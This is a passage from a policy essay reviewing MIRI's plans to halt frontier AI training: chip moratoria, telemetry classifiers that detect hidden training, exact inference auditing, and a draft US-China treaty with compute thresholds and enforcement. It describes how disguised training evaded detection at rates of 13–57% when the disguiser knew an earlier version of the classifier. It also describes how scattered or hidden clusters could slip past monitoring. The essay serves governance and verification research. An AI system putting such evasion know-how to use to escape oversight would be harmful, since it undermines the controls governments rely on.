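The "chip production moratorium" would act much earlier, by stopping the manufacture of new AI chips worldwide. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the supply of AI compute will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. Advanced chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, and rivals could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that the factories had closed, without knowing what any chip was computing. The moratorium would put Abecassis's preference for an early red line into practice, and Barnett and colleagues say one country could impose it alone as a last resort.

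They suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on existing chips or on research. This seems optimistic. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed stock of chips could do the work of 81 times as many after four years and about 59,000 times as many after ten. The plan could work for decades only if a shortage of new chips greatly slowed algorithmic progress, or if governments restricted research.

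### Telling training from inference

The team's 2026 papers address the weakest part of this toolkit, checking what chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart had doubted that inspectors could tell training from inference by readings such as power draw, because a state might disguise its work at modest cost. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They sampled these once a second. None of the measurements reveals code, weights or training data.

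Training leaves a physical trace because it uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. Inference sends data forward through the model. Training also runs a backward pass to work out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass.

Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 training, inference and unrelated workloads on nine Nvidia chip models, and built a classifier that distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and then improved the classifier. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several data-centre chips together, even when that kind of disguise was new to it. When someone disguising training knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%.

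This is better than Scher and Thiergart's doubts suggested, but the largest tests used eight chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. The classifier also raised false alarms on about 3% of work that was not training. At a site with 10,000 chips, that could mean hundreds of alarms at once, although inspectors could reduce the number by accepting more missed training runs. The results also depend on secure hardware to stop the operator from altering the readings, and Barnett and colleagues had graded such hardware "low" a year earlier.

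### Reproducing inference exactly

Re-running a sample of declared work is also an imperfect check, because two runs of the same model can give slightly different numbers even when the declaration is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips perform huge numbers of additions in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Auditors have therefore had to accept approximate matches, which leave some room for hidden activity.

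Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are almost always predictable. To reproduce a result exactly, an auditor needs to know five things:

- the chip model
- the exact weights
- how the operator split the model across chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the last changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one whole number per step. The exceptions came from a few software routines in which the order of additions depends on timing. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. It exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values from one part of a small language model.

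An auditor can check a random sample of an operator's records instead of repeating everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are. On Cankaya's lower estimate, about 30 server processors could do that many checks in a day.

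The experiments covered only inference on Nvidia chips. They still matter for a ban on training, because chip time verifiably spent on inference can't have gone to training. But sampling from a log can expose only false entries, and an auditor also needs to know whether the log leaves out any work.

### A system for rivals

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from June 2026, proposes to solve this by recording all the traffic into and out of a group of AI servers. It would work in four steps:

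1. Simple devices on the network cables compute hashes of the traffic. The inspecting government receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. The inspecting government picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce data that match them.
3. In a sealed room on the site, at least three computers re-run the work. The operator's side trusts one of them, the inspecting government another, and a third party the last.
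4. If the computers agree, a short verdict in an agreed format leaves the room.

This approach spares each government from having to trust the other's chips. Both need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into two. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on building complex chips that two rival states would both trust. Arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's view is a marked change from the 2024 report, which relied heavily on the prospect of secure processors that both sides would trust.

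Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet built such a system. It would need constant physical security and defences against data leaking out through radio signals or power lines. Monitoring training rather than inference would mean tapping much faster connections or sealing off much larger groups of chips. The two governments would also need a way to tell cheating from a technical fault, which has not been settled, and an agreement could collapse if they treated every fault as a violation.

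The draft also goes beyond what a halt on training requires. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to check what approved models are used for, so samples of users' requests would go into the sealed room. The design keeps the requests from leaving the room, but people may still object to a foreign government's computer reading them.

### Advice to the US government

In March 2025, the team sent the US government a milder version of its programme. MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* discussed keeping the US ahead in technology, restricting the spread of dangerous AI, export controls, and coordination with China. MIRI said these recommendations made sense regardless of one's view of extinction risk. Barnett and Scher later made a similar argument for the off switch.

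American leadership in AI fits the team's plan, even though the team wants everyone to stop. The US would need a large lead to pause alone, and export controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to join an agreement for it to work. In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". It supported exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, which a halt would also need, but its purpose was to win the competition that MIRI wants to end.

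The team commented on the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports in a document dated 14 May. According to MIRI, the comment discussed how export controls affect AI risks and proposed specific changes. The Commerce Department had announced the day before that it would rescind the rule.

The September paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, covers legal challenges, an obstacle that the readiness grades leave out. If a government required licences for AI models or classified dangerous research as secret, companies or researchers could challenge either policy in court. The paper examines the risks under the First Amendment (which protects free speech), the Fourteenth Amendment, and administrative law (which governs what federal agencies may do). These risks matter for the halt because Barnett and colleagues' list includes limits on releasing models openly and bans on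 some algorithmic research.

In November MIRI welcomed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act as "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophic and existential risks. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the bill in September. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems that had not complied with it. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of government model evaluations as "high", so the government could start such a programme quickly. But Scher and Thiergart found that evaluations can show that a model has dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out, and the programme's tests would have the same weakness.

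## November 2025: the draft agreement and the objections to it

The tentative treaty that MIRI put online in September 2025 gave a central international authority the job of checking that countries had halted. In the draft that Scher and colleagues published in November, the United States and China would instead do most of the checking themselves, using their existing intelligence agencies, and an international body would coordinate the work. The draft has 15 articles, with notes on the reasons and precedents for each. The team describes the numbers in the draft as guesses and expects negotiators to revise them.

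### Who would run it

The US and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The Council would act only by consensus. Each member could veto proposals from a Coalition Technical Body, which would keep the chip registers, write the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt amendments.

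The US and China would probably both insist on vetoes, but the vetoes weaken enforcement. A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours, but the Council must approve each one by consensus. Under the draft, the US and China could therefore each block inspections on their own soil, where a secret project would be most dangerous. The other country would have to rely on spying, pressure and whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum.

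Most of these measures come from arms control. The challenge inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch factory gates for 13 years and, in some cases, X-ray the vehicles that left. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a numerical limit like the ones the team wants for training. Scher and colleagues claim only that these precedents show such measures are feasible, not that they would work for AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the team thinks that even one such failure with superintelligence would be intolerable.

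Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it and few governments recognise it as a state. The team suggests something similar to Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

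### The limits on training and chips

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

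These limits are low. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, and leading models had passed that size well before the draft appeared. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, while a developer can estimate FLOP before training starts. MIRI admits that any threshold is a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

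To enforce the limits on training, governments would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites under continuous monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. If inspectors could not rule out banned training at a site, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

The figure of 16 follows partly from the thresholds. Sixteen H100s at full speed do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations a second. Real training reaches perhaps half the theoretical speed, but developers can use 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, so the two roughly cancel out. At that rate, an unregistered cluster of this size would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. The table gives the times for clusters of other sizes and the dates by which the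 team thinks governments could register them.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The two-year date for the smallest clusters conflicts with the draft, which gives countries 120 days to find and register everything above the limit. The team also concedes that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and MIRI writes that governments probably could not reliably monitor a limit of 16. Small clusters would be a weak point even if training methods never improved.

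### Why the draft restricts research

Training methods improve, which makes the thresholds less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² after log 100 ÷ log *r* years. At the historical rate, a threefold reduction each year, that is 4.2 years. A small unregistered cluster that would need two years to reach that capability now could then reach it in a week.

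Scher's later estimate of algorithmic progress, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is much worse, at 16 to 60 times a year. The 4.2 years would shrink to 20 months at the lower rate and to 13 or 14 months at the higher rate.

The two estimates cover different years and different stages of training. Anson Ho and colleagues derived the threefold rate from models of 2012 to 2023 and looked at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a mass of data. Scher used models of 2023 to 2025 and included post-training, the training that follows. For each of several levels on an index of benchmark scores, he traced how the least compute anyone had used to reach it fell over time. The median rate was 16 times a year, and an average with weights he chose himself gave 60. He forecast 20 times for the following year, with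 an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

Scher's rates measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already achieved. Nobody has achieved superintelligence, so the rates aren't direct evidence of how soon a small training run could produce it. They are better evidence that small training runs will soon be able to reproduce models like today's best. All such estimates are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten, and most of the gains may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

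Scher and his co-authors therefore propose that governments ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, helps developers spread training over many sites, or improves AI chips. They call this proposal controversial and "normally a bad idea". Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. If Epoch AI is right about data, the restrictions would also have to cover people who only assemble better training data.

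Limits on chips alone would probably not be enough for this. In July 2025, the team's paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimated the computing power used to develop 36 innovations in the pre-training of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About two-thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds needed less than 10²² FLOP, so the draft's chip limits would have stopped only around a third of them. The estimates are rough, and they leave out the computing power needed to confirm that a new idea still works at large scale. The list of approved methods would make that step harder, at least on monitored chips.

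Governments would mostly have to watch people to check that research has stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier work. Officials could interview them, keep track of where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside former AI laboratories. By mid-2026 the team had 28 candidate methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable. The team had no precise definition of the research it wanted to restrict when it published the draft.

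By one guess from within the team, taking the top 500 researchers off frontier work would slow algorithmic progress to about a third of its current rate. The 4.2 years would then become 12 or 13 years, and the 13 or 14 months would become a little over three years. A ban this effective would add valuable time, but a halt lasting decades would need either a stricter ban or steadily lower thresholds.

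### Cheating and staying outside

Some critics expect China to sign and then keep developing AI in secret. The team answers that a large data centre is hard to hide. Investigators could compare sales records with declared chips, look for unusual power use, and interview the technicians who build and cool data centres. The team still expects investigators to miss some chips. One member guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, and hopes the number would fall as the chips wore out. Even 10,000 H100s running for a year could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 300 times the banned amount. The team's answer therefore depends on the hidden chips being scattered, or on somebody noticing when an operator brings them together.

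Scattered chips could still train a model if developers found ways to cope with slow connections between sites. Without losses from those connections, 24 clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Two hundred such clusters, with about $100 million of chips, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. In April 2026 the team concluded in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that combining inspections with other methods made it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret, even by disguising its internet traffic.

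Barnett (2026) sounds more worried in *The Closing Window*, where he lists distributed training among the trends that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He notes that leading companies keep publishing research on it. Governments might respond by limiting the memory of unregistered clusters. If that failed, they could lower the 16-chip limit, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

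To deal with countries that refuse to join, the coalition would deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, forbid its own people to help them with banned research, and offer members access to shared computing as a reason to sign. If the US, China and their close allies joined, a country outside the coalition would find it nearly impossible to make state-of-the-art chips. It could still work on algorithms, but the team thinks a country with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

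If a country came close to building superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. The draft then authorises "Protective Actions": cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Any member could act on credible evidence, but it would have to explain its purpose publicly, stop once the threat had ended and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence.

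The team cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the US and China do, so attacking either of them for breaking the agreement could start a nuclear war. The Council also could not condemn either country without that country's consent. The draft relies mainly on each leader's belief that superintelligence would kill their own people too to restrain these two countries, which matter most.

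### Abuse of power, timing and the way out

The team had already accepted that governments could abuse an off switch. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. Besides shared control, they suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, but don't work them out in detail. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Their argument about who would control a superintelligence is strong for readers who expect one soon, but other readers will see a lot of surveillance and little in return.

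Others would rather wait, and pause only once the danger is clearer. The team replies that there may be no clear signal, and a dangerous model would be very hard to get rid of. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies of a model's weights on many machines, and that the weights of the top open models take only about a terabyte. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

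MacAskill thought AI could help with alignment. Others hope it could do the research itself, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that the first human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy. They concede that relying on AI to do the research might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble.

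This disagreement also underlies the complaint that the draft has no exit plan, which critics made on the forum where the team posted it. These critics favour a controlled takeoff, in which an international authority lets developers build the most capable models they can safely control and uses them to work on alignment. They argue that a research ban would slow alignment too, and that access to smarter AI may matter more than extra years. They also doubt that a halt could last for decades. Regimes of this kind often broke down in war games they had run.

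Defenders of the draft reply that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a several-year record of success, experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, misuse controls were strong, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. In the meantime, the technical body could approve large experiments for safety research.

It is hard to see how researchers would build that record. Rob Bensinger had argued against MacAskill that tests on weaker systems reveal little about more capable ones. If he is right, years of success with today's models would not show that the methods work for superintelligence, and the halt could end only if somebody developed a much better theory of how these systems work. If he is wrong, the critics' gradual approach looks better than the team allows. The draft leaves the decision to future leaders, who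 would presumably know more.

### The proposal in late 2026

The team imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, between November 2026 and November 2027. The thresholds may already be too loose by then, because algorithmic progress lets developers do more with the same compute. After one year at the slower rate of progress, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that had previously needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the fastest rate, it could match one that had needed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

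The draft also assumes that no dangerous model exists yet, since controls on training would not be enough if one did. In June 2026 Barnett still thought that existing systems were not catastrophically dangerous and that people could keep using them during a halt. His broad definition of a dangerous model includes one that could substantially help to develop a catastrophic successor, or that somebody could modify to do so. He warns that companies are racing to automate AI research, and that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it.

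Because the political will for the full agreement did not exist in 2025, Scher and colleagues also sketched a slower route in six stages. The US and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration and sharing some information. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports and give notice of large training runs. The third stage would be negotiations on binding limits and trials of the verification methods, and the fourth would be the full agreement. The last two would be solving the remaining problems and building superintelligence safely.

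The two governments have since begun something like the early stages. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither side's account describes a limit on training. The American think tank IFP wants the US to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, which the team's first stage also calls for.
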